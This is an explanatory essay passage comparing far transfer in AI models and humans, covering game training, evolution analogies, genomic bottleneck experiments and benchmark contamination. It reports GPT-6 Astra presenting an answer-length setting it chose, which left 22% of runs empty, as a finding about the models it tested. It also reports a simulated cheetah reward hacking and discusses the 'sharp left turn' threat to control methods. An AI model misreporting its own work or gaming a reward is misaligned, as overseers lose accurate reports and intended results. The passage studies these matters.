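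The games were also closer to the models' tests than chess was to the children's. The *SPIRAL* models played the games and took the tests in text, wrote out their reasoning in both, and were tested with their weights as training had left them. The children played chess on a board against an opponent, then took a written test alone a year later. Of Barnett and Ceci's nine dimensions, the *SPIRAL* tests were clearly far from the training only in subject matter. The models also trained on about 51,000 samples of play, whereas a child might play a hundred games of chess in 30 hours.

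In the human studies, far transfer almost vanished when the control group did some other demanding activity. The networks did better in a similar comparison. The Snake run with random labels closely resembles such a control group, because it used the same pictures, number of examples and form of answer as the run with correct labels. The model trained on correct labels still scored 7.5 points higher in geometry and 27.2 higher on block scenes, though only 1.9 higher in mathematics. These figures cannot be converted into the effect sizes from the human studies, because those divide by the spread of scores among people, and two copies of a model have no comparable spread.

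The results don't really conflict, but they show that a forecaster can't assume games won't improve a network's mathematics just because they don't improve children's. That inference fails if the network has abilities it doesn't yet use, while the children were already using theirs. The inference is more plausible for a model that has been thoroughly trained in reasoning.

### Sutskever's two students

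A model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one and, when told about that, bring back the first. Sutskever compared two programming students, one with 10,000 hours of practice and one with 100, to explain such mistakes. In his interview with Patel, he suggested that companies had been choosing their reinforcement learning tasks with the tests in mind, which would make their models like the student with 10,000 hours.

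The story is persuasive, but it is easy to take the wrong lesson from it. Suppose a student's contest score is the sum of general ability, $a$, and the benefit of $h$ hours of practice:

$$\text{score} = a + f(h)$$

If two students score about the same after 10,000 hours and 100 hours of practice, the one who practised less must have greater general ability, which is a good reason to hire that student. A high score after heavy drill is therefore weak evidence of general ability. But the comparison doesn't show that drill makes anyone narrower. If the 100-hour student practised for another 9,900 hours, their general ability would stay the same.

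There is some evidence that drill can make a model narrower. When Liu and colleagues trained a model against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite instead of against itself, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores improved less than with self-play. The model had apparently learned to exploit one opponent. The study of six domains found that selecting training problems by difficulty improved results within a domain but harmed transfer to others. In *Play to Generalize*, four of the rival models lost between 0.6 and 5 points on general vision tests, while the game-trained model lost 0.2.

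Sutskever's larger claim is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He pointed out that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data a model is trained on but already avoids mistakes that models make, and that a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. He granted that evolution might explain the driving, since our ancestors needed good eyesight and movement. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and both are too recent for evolution to have prepared them. He concluded that people may have a better way of learning.

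The experiments with games measure how much a given piece of extra training improves a distant skill, and by that measure some networks did better than the children in the chess trial. Sutskever's claim is about how much competence a learner gets from all its experience, and how well that competence holds up in ordinary use. A learner could do well on one measure and badly on the other, so the experiments neither confirm nor refute his claim.

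Epoch AI, a research group, has tested the second more directly by giving models its own staff's work. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026) marked the results by the standards they apply to employees. A score of 100% would mean that a model could take over the task. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented this as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to work from but still produced a cluttered chart.

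In the next round, in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results. This fits Sutskever's story, in which a high test score is weak evidence of ability outside the tests. Epoch's staff do have an advantage, because they know from experience what their colleagues want. That can explain why a model made a chart in the wrong style, but not why it failed to notice that its own settings had caused the missing answers.

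Other recent evidence goes against him. In OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation reports that the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts a player into unfamiliar environments to explore. This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that models are slower than people to learn something new, unless Astra had already practised on many similar puzzles, in which case it would again resemble the 10,000-hour student. The result may not hold for longer tasks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described a test in July in which models repeatedly played a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, and showed little sign of learning from their mistakes.

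## Does AI training correspond to evolution, to childhood or to culture?

The teenagers in Sutskever's example learn to drive in about ten hours, but only after some 16 years of childhood and hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Comparing them with an AI model requires deciding which part of the model's training corresponds to those ten hours. Every prediction about networks based on findings about people depends on matching stages in this way.

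The table compares three processes that build up information in people with three in a language model. The last column describes the learning that happens within one step of each process, with the process itself treated as an outer loop. A brain update is one small change to the brain's connections.

| Process | What it stores | What reaches the next round | What sets the objective | Learning inside one outer step |
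|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Genes | Genes of those who reproduce | Survival and reproduction | One generation: about 1.2 billion brain updates per person |
| One lifetime | Connections in a brain | Only what other people picked up | Inborn rewards and errors in predicting the senses | One brain update: no further learning inside it |
| Culture | Skills, customs, books | Whatever the next generation learns | What people choose to teach and copy | One generation: the same 1.2 billion updates, with part of the result kept |
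| Pretraining | Weights | All the weights, which go on to fine-tuning | Predicting human text | One weight update: temporary adaptation to each passage |
| Fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning | The same weights | All the weights, until developers train a new model | Sample answers, scores, users' ratings | One weight update: temporary adaptation to each example or attempt |
| In-context learning | Temporary activity in the network | Nothing, unless the system saves notes | The user's prompt | No weight updates |

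No process in a model fully matches a human one. Pretraining resembles evolution because it comes first, learning within a lifetime because it stores its results as connection strengths, and culture because it passes on what earlier people worked out. Two writers can therefore compare pretraining to different human processes and each point to a real similarity.

In *The space of minds* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, considers the objective the most important difference between animals and models. He points out that an animal must cope with many kinds of problem because failure at any of them can kill it, while a model that miscounts the letters in a word faces no such penalty. He therefore expects models to have more uneven abilities than animals, even if both learn well.

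### Why the human leap may not repeat

Soares's argument from the moon landing pairs AI training with evolution. He also predicts a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly spread to many new fields and the methods for controlling it stop working. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, rejects the pairing in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). His argument has five steps:

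1. In most species, what an animal learns dies with it, and only genetic change accumulates.
2. Brains learn far faster than natural selection changes genes.
3. Humans began to pass on part of what they learned through culture.
4. Learning that every generation had previously lost could now build up, so human abilities shot ahead while individual brains improved only gradually.
5. AI developers don't throw learning away on this scale, so AI training has no comparable reserve to release.

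To estimate the difference in speed, Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

$$2 \times 60 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365 \times 20 \approx 1.26 \text{ billion}$$

He rounds this to 1.2 billion. Natural selection makes one update in the same time. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the culture, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic change.

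The estimate treats one brain update as equal to one generation of selection. Pope thinks the brain update is probably worth more, but much of what people learn adds nothing to culture, as when each child learns to walk. The conclusion can hold even if the estimate is far off, because on Pope's assumptions culture would be slower than genetic change only if it kept less than about a billionth of what people learn.

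To repeat evolution's pattern, a developer would have to train a learner from scratch for a billion steps, delete it, adjust the design slightly and begin again. Developers instead put most of their computation into one large run. Pope mentions a nested training method that used 10 to 40 times more computation on its inner loop, and a follow-up that got about the same results after removing almost all of that loop. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* adds that even when developers search automatically for the best settings, people have designed most of the learning algorithm inside that search.

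Pope concedes that each new model starts from scratch, which wastes the computation spent on its predecessors. But the waste is small if each run is much larger than the last. With tenfold growth, all the earlier runs together come to

$$\frac{1}{10} + \frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{1000} + \dots = \frac{1}{9}$$

of the latest one. Reusing them perfectly would be like making the latest run 11% bigger, which is nothing like a factor of 100,000.

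### Widening the data and starting again

Pope concludes that human abilities became broad because people widened what they learn from. He describes science as a way of extending humanity's training data into new fields. If he is right, a network's range should grow as its data covers more fields, without a sudden jump in generality.

He also concludes that people in ancestral and modern settings are separate training runs. To test generalisation, researchers normally train a system in one setting and then move the same system to another. Human history contains no such test, because the people who grew up avoiding poisonous berries never had to do astrophysics, and astrophysicists have had years of mathematics and physics lessons.

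This removes the most striking example of far transfer from the case for broad AI, because astrophysicists learn astrophysics by practising it. But much the same inherited brain design can learn both to avoid berries and to do astrophysics, so the human case is still evidence that a learning method can succeed on problems that played no part in its selection. That is a weaker claim than that skill at avoiding berries carries over to astrophysics.

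Pope prefers to compare AI training to learning within one lifetime. Filan (2023), who interviewed him, describes his approach, shard theory, as focused on what the two processes have in common. Pope claims only that lifetime learning tells us far more about AI than evolution does, and he thinks evolution tells us very little.

### Does knowing the cause make the analogy worthless?

Pope says that evolution should play no part in forecasts of AI progress if we understand why the human leap happened and AI development lacks that cause. He imagines a carmaker, EVO-Inc., whose cars explode because the "insane space clowns" in charge used landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn nothing about their own cars from those explosions.

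In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, calls this quite a leap. He says that standard would make us discard most arguments from past cases, since we usually understand something about why each case turned out as it did. He adds that if a company that used landmines as hubcaps had come to dominate the car market, knowing that would help us decide how far to trust carmakers.

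His main argument is that if human abilities had grown slowly and steadily over millions of years, it would seem reasonable to think a sudden leap in AI less likely. The sudden leap in human abilities must therefore raise our estimate of that likelihood.

The logic is sound, but it doesn't say by how much. Let $G$ be the claim that learning systems in general tend to leap ahead, and $L$ the observation that humans did. Bayes' rule gives:

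$$P(G \mid L) = \frac{P(L \mid G)\,P(G)}{P(L \mid G)\,P(G) + P(L \mid \text{not } G)\,(1 - P(G))}$$

Suppose we start out 30% confident in $G$, and $G$ would make the human leap certain. If culture had a 95% chance of causing the leap without $G$, observing the leap raises our confidence only to 31%. If the leap had a 20% chance of happening without $G$, our confidence rises to 68%. So Mowshowitz is right that the leap is some evidence for $G$, but Pope could be right that it is close to none, depending on how sure we are that culture explains the leap.

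Mowshowitz also objects to Pope's list of conditions that a developer would have to meet to reproduce the human leap. They include deliberately creating an inner learner, giving it billions of times more optimisation power than the outer process, and leaving it unsupervised. Mowshowitz thinks the inner learner need not be created deliberately or have billions of times more power, since it only has to be better at the tasks that matter. This is a fair point about dangerous AI in general, but Pope's list covers only leaps with the same cause as the human one.

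The two also disagree about whether AI might acquire something like culture. Pope accepts that progress could speed up sharply if AI systems do AI research or seek out their own training data, but he expects a smaller jump than the human one because neither process would suddenly introduce a learner many orders of magnitude faster than any before it. Mowshowitz replies that AI systems doing AI research are much like people working out how to teach others, and that many fast copies of a capable AI researcher could speed up progress by orders of magnitude. He adds that if human breadth came from better teaching and accumulated tools, that is a reason to expect AI to become broader too. This seems right if developers or the AI systems can supply the equivalent of new lessons.

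Mowshowitz accepts that separate training runs would explain why modern people behave differently from their ancestors. But he doesn't find this reassuring, because the outcome would then depend heavily on the data and conditions of each run, and AI developers keep changing both.

### What made culture take off?

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, disputes Pope's account of the history. In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (2023), he describes it as somewhere between "speculative" and "wrong". He points out that animals already pass information to their young without genes, by teaching them, by being imitated, and by altering their surroundings, as beavers do with dams. About 10% of neurons in parts of the monkey cortex respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it, which Kulveit takes to be a powerful channel for imitation. He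 asks why evolution had not already led animals to pass on more learning, if doing so was such an easy gain.

Kulveit's alternative is that culture became a second process of evolution. Once ideas and practices spread from brain to brain faster than they died out, they could vary and compete, and this process led to the use of fire, symbolic language and trade. People's ability to pass on information could then have grown because there was more worth passing on. He imagines a 128-bit spell that gives anyone who repeats it a 50% advantage in survival and reproduction. Our ancestors might have been able to pass on the spell long before anyone discovered it.

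Modern people's unusual capacity for learning from others can't settle the matter, because it may be a result of culture rather than its cause. Kulveit notes that Chihuahuas differ greatly from wolves, but latent loyalty in their ancestors did not cause their domestication.

One reader answered that channels such as imitation can't carry much general knowledge without symbolic language. Kulveit replied that symbolic language is the kind of invention that could arrive suddenly. Another reader argued that Neanderthals seem to have reached the limit of what they could pass on, since their stone tools stayed functionally the same for half a million years while our own species' technology advanced faster and faster. That would support Pope's view, but the tools could equally have stayed the same because Neanderthals never found the right idea.

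The timing doesn't settle the question either. Patel and Karpathy discussed Pope's argument in *AGI is still a decade away* (2025), and Patel said that people seem to have had modern brains 60,000 years ago but took up farming only about 10,000 years ago. We'd expect a long delay if knowledge had to build up slowly at first, but also if people were waiting for the right invention.

Like Pope, Kulveit distrusts strong conclusions from evolution. But he thinks we understand the leap too poorly to use it with confidence in either direction, whereas Pope thinks we understand it well enough to rule out the analogy. If anything, Kulveit says, the sudden success of culture makes sudden leaps in AI more plausible. His doubts don't affect the point about separate training runs, which only requires that each brain learns in its own surroundings.

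### A crude substitute for evolution

In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) agrees that AI training works very differently from evolution, but he argues that both give a learner a head start. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it couldn't have learned from scratch by trial and error. Evolution prepared its brain to do this. A network also needs a head start, and because developers aren't going to rerun evolution, they train it on internet text instead. "Pretraining is our crappy evolution," Karpathy writes. He calls the result a ghost, an imperfect copy of what people have written.

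Patel objected that pretraining passes on knowledge itself, whereas evolution passes on a way of acquiring it, since a genome is far too small to describe every connection in a brain. Karpathy replied that pretraining both fills the model with facts and builds the machinery for problem-solving and in-context learning. He suspects that the facts get in the way, because models rely on them too much when a problem is unlike anything on the internet.

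If pretraining corresponds to evolution, in-context learning might correspond to learning over a lifetime. Karpathy uses a shorter timescale, comparing what is in the prompt to working memory and what is in the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago. Patel calculated that the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights has about 0.07 bits of weight storage for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its pretraining data. While processing a prompt, it stores about 320 kilobytes per token, some 35 million times as much. Storage space is a poor measure of learning, since much of it may be redundant, but the figures are consistent with the comparison to working memory.

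Patel also suggested that models acquire culture automatically, because developers can train them on the same text and on one another's output. Karpathy disagreed, saying in October 2025 that models had no real equivalent of writing books for other models and building on them. Some systems already saved notes to a file for later use, which he had described as a way of learning through text without changing the weights. A model that reads its own notes can build on earlier work, so saving notes looks more like an early form of culture than evolution.

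Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, told Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential* (2026) that pretraining lies somewhere between evolution and human learning, and in-context learning between long-term and short-term human learning. He was trying to explain why models need trillions of words when people manage with far fewer. Models are very slow learners if pretraining is like childhood, but if it partly replaces evolution, some of those words make up for a head start that people inherit. Patel asked why companies build special training tasks for ordinary office software if models learn so well from a prompt. Amodei answered that the purpose is breadth, since training on many tasks should help with tasks that nobody included.

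Sutskever has said that pretraining has no human analogue. He told Patel that it is an attempt to fill the role of both childhood and evolution, but that a child ends up knowing less and understanding it more deeply. Evolution may also supply things that text doesn't. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and could still speak well and solve small puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggests that emotions give people a built-in sense of how well they are doing, and he isn't certain that pretraining can provide one. A single patient can't show that a network needs emotions, but the case illustrates how training could match evolution or childhood in the knowledge it provides and still lack something else that learning depends on.

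### The chess lessons under three pairings

The English trial found no gain in mathematics from chess lessons. Whether we should expect the same result in a language model depends on which part of its training corresponds to those lessons.

| Pretraining corresponds to | The chess lessons correspond to | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood up to age nine | A short course of fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on a game will do little for mathematics |
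| Evolution | Examples or advice in a prompt | A prompt about a game will do little for mathematics |
| Inheriting a culture | Nothing in pretraining, since the trial taught individual children | None about adding chess books to the pretraining data |

If pretraining corresponds to evolution, a long and varied course of fine-tuning corresponds to childhood and school. The relevant evidence is then the research on schooling, which found gains in intelligence scores. A forecaster who compares pretraining to evolution rather than to childhood would therefore expect some far transfer from fine-tuning instead of almost none.

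The experiments with games don't settle which pairing is right. In Liu and colleagues' work, base models gained far more than models with more previous training, which could suggest that a base model is like a child at the start of childhood and a more fully trained one is closer to a nine-year-old. But if part of that gain came only from practice in giving readable answers, that part has no obvious counterpart in children.

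## What difference does it make that a trained network has no genome?

Patel's objection to Karpathy was that pretraining passes on knowledge, whereas evolution passes on a way of acquiring it. The objection depends on how much information a genome can hold. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compared that amount with the information needed to describe a human brain.

The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries two bits:

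$$2 \times 3 \times 10^9 = 6 \times 10^9 \text{ bits}$$

That is less than a gigabyte. A brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or $10^{14}$ connections altogether. Picking out one neuron from $10^{11}$ takes $\log_2 10^{11} \approx 37$ bits, so a list of what connects to what would need

$$10^{14} \times 37 = 3.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}$$

This is about 600,000 times what the whole genome can hold, and the list doesn't even include how strong each connection is. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) find a similar gap for the cortex, the brain's outer layer, putting the genome at roughly $10^9$ bits and the cortex's connections at $10^{15}$ or more. Zador calls this gap the genomic bottleneck.

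Some animals have a genome large enough to specify all their neural wiring. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of every possible connection has $302^2$, or about 91,000, entries. Its genome holds about 200 million bits, enough to store the table about 2,000 times over, and genetically similar worms do have nearly identical wiring.

A larger brain has to grow from rules. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" is a very short rule, but it can wire a grid of any size. The cortex seems to repeat similar small circuits many times, and the parts that handle sight and hearing have much the same wiring. Zador infers that evolution passes on general rules of this kind, and that each animal then builds on them by learning. Rat pups, for example, form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest. The tendency to make maps is inborn, but each pup has to learn its own surroundings.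 *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* includes another example, in which an inborn tendency to look at faces would fill a baby's experience with social information and a general learning process could learn the rest.

A gigabyte of genome has room for some specific behaviour. Deer mice, for example, dig the burrows typical of their own species even when foster mothers of another species raise them. But the genome has no room for all the detail an adult has learned. Even a much bigger genome wouldn't pass that detail on, because what an animal learns doesn't change the DNA its offspring inherit.

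### Could a small genome be an advantage?

Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, where Zador works, describes how he came to wonder whether the genome's limited capacity is what makes people so clever. His 2019 paper explains why it might be, using a number puzzle. What comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? Most people answer 10, from the rule $f(x) = 2x$. But this rule fits the four numbers just as well:

$$f(x) = 2x + \tfrac{4}{3}(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)(x-4)$$

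A learner with enough adjustable numbers can fit any data in many ways, most of which go wrong on the next case, whereas a learner with only two has to use a straight line. Limited capacity is therefore an inductive bias, meaning that it favours some generalisations over others before the learner has seen the data. Zador presents this idea as a formal version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits.

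Genome size varies a lot between species, and the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours. Zador takes this as a hint that the limit on our genome's size is useful, since evolution could have given people a larger one. But if larger genomes are possible and much of ours has no known function, space may not be what limits inheritance. Mutation is a more likely limit, because longer working instructions give it more to damage, and natural selection has to remove the damage in every generation. That would keep the instructions short whether or not short instructions helped anyone to generalise.

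### Growing a large network from a small one

Shuvaev and colleagues tested the idea on artificial networks. In their method, a large network does the task and a much smaller one, the genomic network, serves as the genome. Every unit in the large network has a binary label, a little like the chemical markers on a neuron's surface. The genomic network takes the labels of two units and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of units produces all the weights of the large network.

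The aim is to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$J = E_0(G) + \lambda H(G)$$

Here $G$ is the genome, $E_0(G)$ is the error the large network makes before any training of its own, and $H(G)$ is the size of the genome, which they measure by counting the genomic network's adjustable numbers. The constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a larger genome. In practice, they chose the genome's size first and then reduced the error as far as they could. They measure the error before training because an animal that can already function at birth is more likely to survive, though they admit that this doesn't explain why young mammals are helpless for so long.

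The two networks train in alternation:

1. The large network trains on the task for a while.
2. The genomic network trains to reproduce the large network's weights from the labels.
3. The genomic network's imperfect copy replaces the large network's weights, and the cycle begins again.

They repeated the cycle 500 times on the image tasks. For the deeper network, they phased in the copies because early copies were too poor to train. The table shows how well the resulting networks recognised new images before any further training. Guessing would score 10%.

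| Task | Adjustable numbers in large network | Compression | Score before training | Score of ordinary network after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs of cars, cats and so on) | 1,369,738 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

In the first row, fewer than 2,000 numbers were enough to build a network that read digits almost as well as a fully trained one. The pattern of the weights mattered, since shuffling them lowered the score to chance. But the shuffled network then learned much faster than usual, so part of the benefit came from having weights of suitable sizes.

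### Does compression help with new tasks?

Shuvaev and colleagues took the compressed network built for digits and trained it on pictures of clothing in the same format. It learned slightly more slowly than a network with random weights, as though it first had to unlearn the digits. If the bottleneck keeps what is general and drops what is specific, the compressed network should have learned faster. They suggest that it didn't because reading digits is too simple a task to require general knowledge of images.

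The CIFAR-10 network didn't learn its own task any faster either. It began with a higher score, but from there it improved at the same rate as an ordinary network that had reached that score by training.

They then trained it to read photographs of house numbers. This took about 20 passes through the data when starting from random weights, and about one when starting with all nine layers copied from an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The compressed version of all nine layers did equally well, although it was generated from 1/92 as many numbers. So about 99% of what the ordinary copy carried over was unnecessary for this purpose.

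Compression sped up learning only when the new network received just the lowest one or two layers and started with random weights in the rest. With only the compressed lowest layer, the network reached 50% accuracy after about 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for an uncompressed copy. The lowest layers of an image network usually detect simple features such as edges, which are useful for almost any picture, while the highest layers are more specific to particular categories. Transferring only the compressed top two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights.

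These results support the idea that the bottleneck picks out general features. But they don't suggest that compression would speed up learning for a developer who can copy every layer, because the uncompressed copy learned house numbers just as fast.

### The cheetah that stopped tumbling

The clearest benefit of compression came with a simulated cheetah with six powered joints, which earns reward for running forward and loses some for using force. Ordinary networks often learned to make it tumble on its head or slide on its back, which earned about as much reward as running. Shuvaev and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designer didn't intend. Networks compressed 4.9-fold made the cheetah run normally from the first attempt.

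They then raised gravity by 50%. Both kinds of network did badly at first. The compressed ones recovered after several hundred attempts, but the uncompressed ones took much longer because sliding and tumbling worked poorly in the stronger gravity.

This is what we'd expect if compression removes tricks that depend on one environment. However, the cheetah's network had only 6,092 adjustable numbers, and the learning curves come from four training runs. The faster recovery may also have come from the normal gait rather than compression. An uncompressed network that happened to learn to run normally might have adapted just as well.

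### How close is this to a real genome?

All these networks are tiny, and their compression is mild by biological standards. A network that played the video game BeamRider kept most of its performance at about 3,500-fold compression, but the human figure is around 600,000-fold. At the human ratio, the genome for the digit network would be a single number.

The method also differs from evolution because it uses gradient descent for both networks and passes what the large network learns in one round, in compressed form, directly into the genome for the next. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic but argue that the overall effect is similar. However, what an animal learns in its lifetime never reaches its genome. The experiment therefore tests the effect of a small genome, but not the effect of a barrier between learning and the genome.

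A genome may pass on more than starting connections. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) applies the bottleneck to the rules by which connections change with experience. Shuvaev and colleagues kept the learning rule fixed and suggest evolving it together with the wiring as a next step. The fixed rule could be one reason their CIFAR-10 network started ahead but learned no faster.

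Real development is partly random, too. In *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability*, Lachi, Huang and colleagues sorted units into types and let the genome specify only an average and a spread for the weights between each pair of types. Each network then drew its weights at random. On images, random wiring did worse than exact wiring under light compression but better under heavy compression. When 100 networks from the same genome controlled a four-legged robot, those that were good on rough ground were no more likely than the rest to be good on stairs. Copies of a trained language model have no such differences, so they all share the same weaknesses.

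### Copying every weight

The version of Llama 3 that Patel discussed has 70 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they take up about $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ bits, nearly 190 times the capacity of the human genome, and every copy of the model has all of them. A model can therefore begin fine-tuning with the words of a particular poem or the quirks of an obscure programming library already in its weights, whereas a child is born without such detail because no genome could carry it.

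Because a trained network has no genome, its success is harder to interpret than an animal's. When a newborn animal can do something complicated, compact inherited rules must account for much of it, because the genome is too small to store a long list of answers. A pretrained model that succeeds could be using a general rule or drawing on thousands of special cases.

The contrast applies only to what a learner starts with. A chess player's knowledge of openings is stored directly in the brain's connections without passing through the genome, so the bottleneck doesn't explain why chess lessons failed to improve children's mathematics. The contrast also depends on comparing pretraining to evolution. If pretraining is more like childhood, the counterpart of the genome is the program that defines the network and its training, and that program is far smaller than a gigabyte. Such a program can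 give the network useful structure before training begins. Convolutional networks, for example, apply the same small feature detector at every position in an image, so they don't have to learn separately that a cat on the left looks like a cat on the right.

Within the learned weights, though, ordinary training doesn't have to reuse anything. Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) show how much difference reuse can make in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*. Their networks read a string of ones and zeros and had to work out whether the last few digits included an odd or even number of ones. Each time a network mastered one length, the researchers added a module for the next, up to 40 digits. The modules were copies of one another, with 20 to 80 units each. Training continued only for the connections from each module to the next and from each module to its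 output.

In some networks, gradient descent set the connections between modules directly. In others, it trained a small generator that produced each connection from three numbers identifying the sending unit, the receiving unit and the module. Both kinds of network solved the task. With direct training, the connections leading into one module were only weakly correlated with those leading into another, with average correlations of 0.05 to 0.14. With the generator, the average correlations were 0.67 to 0.90.

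So direct training missed a simple, repeated solution. Some generators were slow to start learning, however, depending on their initial random weights. With modules of fewer than 60 units, the networks from the generator were also more robust when Hamidi and colleagues added random noise to the connections. They tested the networks only on this task and a similar memory task, each time with training on that task, so the experiment doesn't show whether reused wiring helps a network learn something new.

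### What else pushes a network towards simple rules?

Language models have no genomic network, but several features of ordinary training do part of the same job.

Language models have limited capacity compared with their training data. Even very good compression of text needs a bit or more per token, and Patel's figure for Llama 3 was only 0.07 bits per token, so the model can have stored only a small fraction of the text word for word. It has to use patterns to predict the rest. This limit forces the model to compress its data rather than its wiring, and it leaves plenty of room for details that come up often.

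Developers also commonly use weight decay, which adds a penalty to the loss:

$$L(w) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The second term is the sum of the squares of all the weights, multiplied by a constant. It shrinks every weight towards zero unless training on the data counteracts this. The formula looks like the one for the genome, but it penalises large weights rather than long descriptions, so a network with very small weights can still have a complicated pattern of connections.

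In distillation, a small model trains to imitate the outputs of a large one. The small model has less room for special cases, which makes distillation the closest of these methods to a genome. But it copies what the large model does on the chosen examples, so it may copy the large model's shortcuts too. Pruning, which removes unneeded connections, can eliminate 90% of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that pruning couldn't replace wiring rules in a brain, because just listing which connections remain in the cortex would take about 260 terabytes.

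Gradient descent may favour simple solutions even without such methods. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* restates an argument from *Risks from Learned Optimization* that training tends to select less complex procedures, which use the general structure of a task instead of memorising answers. A rough counting argument also supports this. Suppose a network has 100 weights, and one solution needs 10 of them to have the right values while another needs 60. The other 90 weights can take any value in the first solution, so far more settings of the network implement it, and training is more likely to find one. Simple solutions are more likely but not guaranteed, as the irregular wiring in Hamidi and colleagues' networks shows.

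Large amounts of data can have the same effect as a small genome. In the number puzzle, the rule that gave 42 was possible only because there were just four numbers to fit. If the fifth number is 10, the straight line is the only curve of that type that fits all five. A language model trains on trillions of tokens, which eliminate a huge number of needlessly complicated rules.

But training data can rule out only the rules that fail on some of it, and compression can't be relied on to pick the right rule from the rest. In the coin game that Levine describes, "move right" worked as well in training as "go to the coin". It is also simpler, because it doesn't require recognising a coin, so a tighter bottleneck might have made the agent's mistake more likely. The cheetah did well because the simple way of moving was also the one the researchers wanted. Placing the coin in different parts of the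 level during training would have ruled out "move right", with or without a bottleneck.

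## What changes when the learner has read almost everything people have written?

Language models get much more varied training than the agent in the coin game did, because developers pretrain them on a large share of the text that people have made public. This makes far transfer hard to measure. A task is near or far only in relation to what the learner has practised, and a language model's training data probably includes most tasks in some form.

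Researchers can avoid this problem when they study a short course of extra training, such as chess lessons or fine-tuning, by comparing learners with and without that training. They can rarely do this for the pretraining of a large commercial model, which costs too much to repeat and usually relies on secret data.

The content of the training text matters as well as its breadth. Much of it records conclusions that people reached after long thought, including comparisons between fields that few individuals would make on their own. Perkins and Salomon's chess player had to notice that controlling the centre of the board has a parallel in politics, whereas a model trained on their article is given that comparison in the text.

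### Where a correct answer can come from

Suppose a model works out how many tiles will cover an L-shaped bathroom floor. If its training data includes the same problem about carpet in an L-shaped bedroom, the model only has to match a near copy. If the data contains no L-shaped rooms but many examples of finding an area by cutting a shape into rectangles, the model has applied a shared procedure to a new shape. If nothing in the data shows how to cut up a shape, the model has extended what it learned about plain rectangles.

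A teacher would give full marks each time. But a model that relied on the carpet problem may fail on a T-shaped room, while one that worked out the method for itself will probably succeed. Researchers can't tell the two apart from the score on the bathroom question, so they have to examine the training data or control it.

### Near copies of test questions

Questions from public tests often end up in training data, which AI researchers call contamination. Developers filter out passages that match a test question word for word, but a reworded question usually gets through. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for reworded test questions in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data.

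They searched all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the pretraining data. A program picked out the passages closest in meaning to each test question, and a language model then judged which of them were the same problem in other words. Every question in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, had at least one such copy. So did 76% of the questions in CodeForces, a harder programming test. The true figure for CodeForces is probably higher, since the search left out most of the pretraining data. Standard filters, all used together, would have removed only 11% of the copies for CodeForces and under 1% for MBPP.

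A copy of a test question in the training data may not have helped the model, so Spiesberger and colleagues tested the effect of copies directly. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of half the questions in a test, then gave it both halves and a related test. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for MBPP and for MuSR, a set of story puzzles such as murder mysteries.

| Test | Extra training | Questions with copies in training | Other questions in the same test | Related test |
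|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | Reworded copies | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | Reworded copies | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

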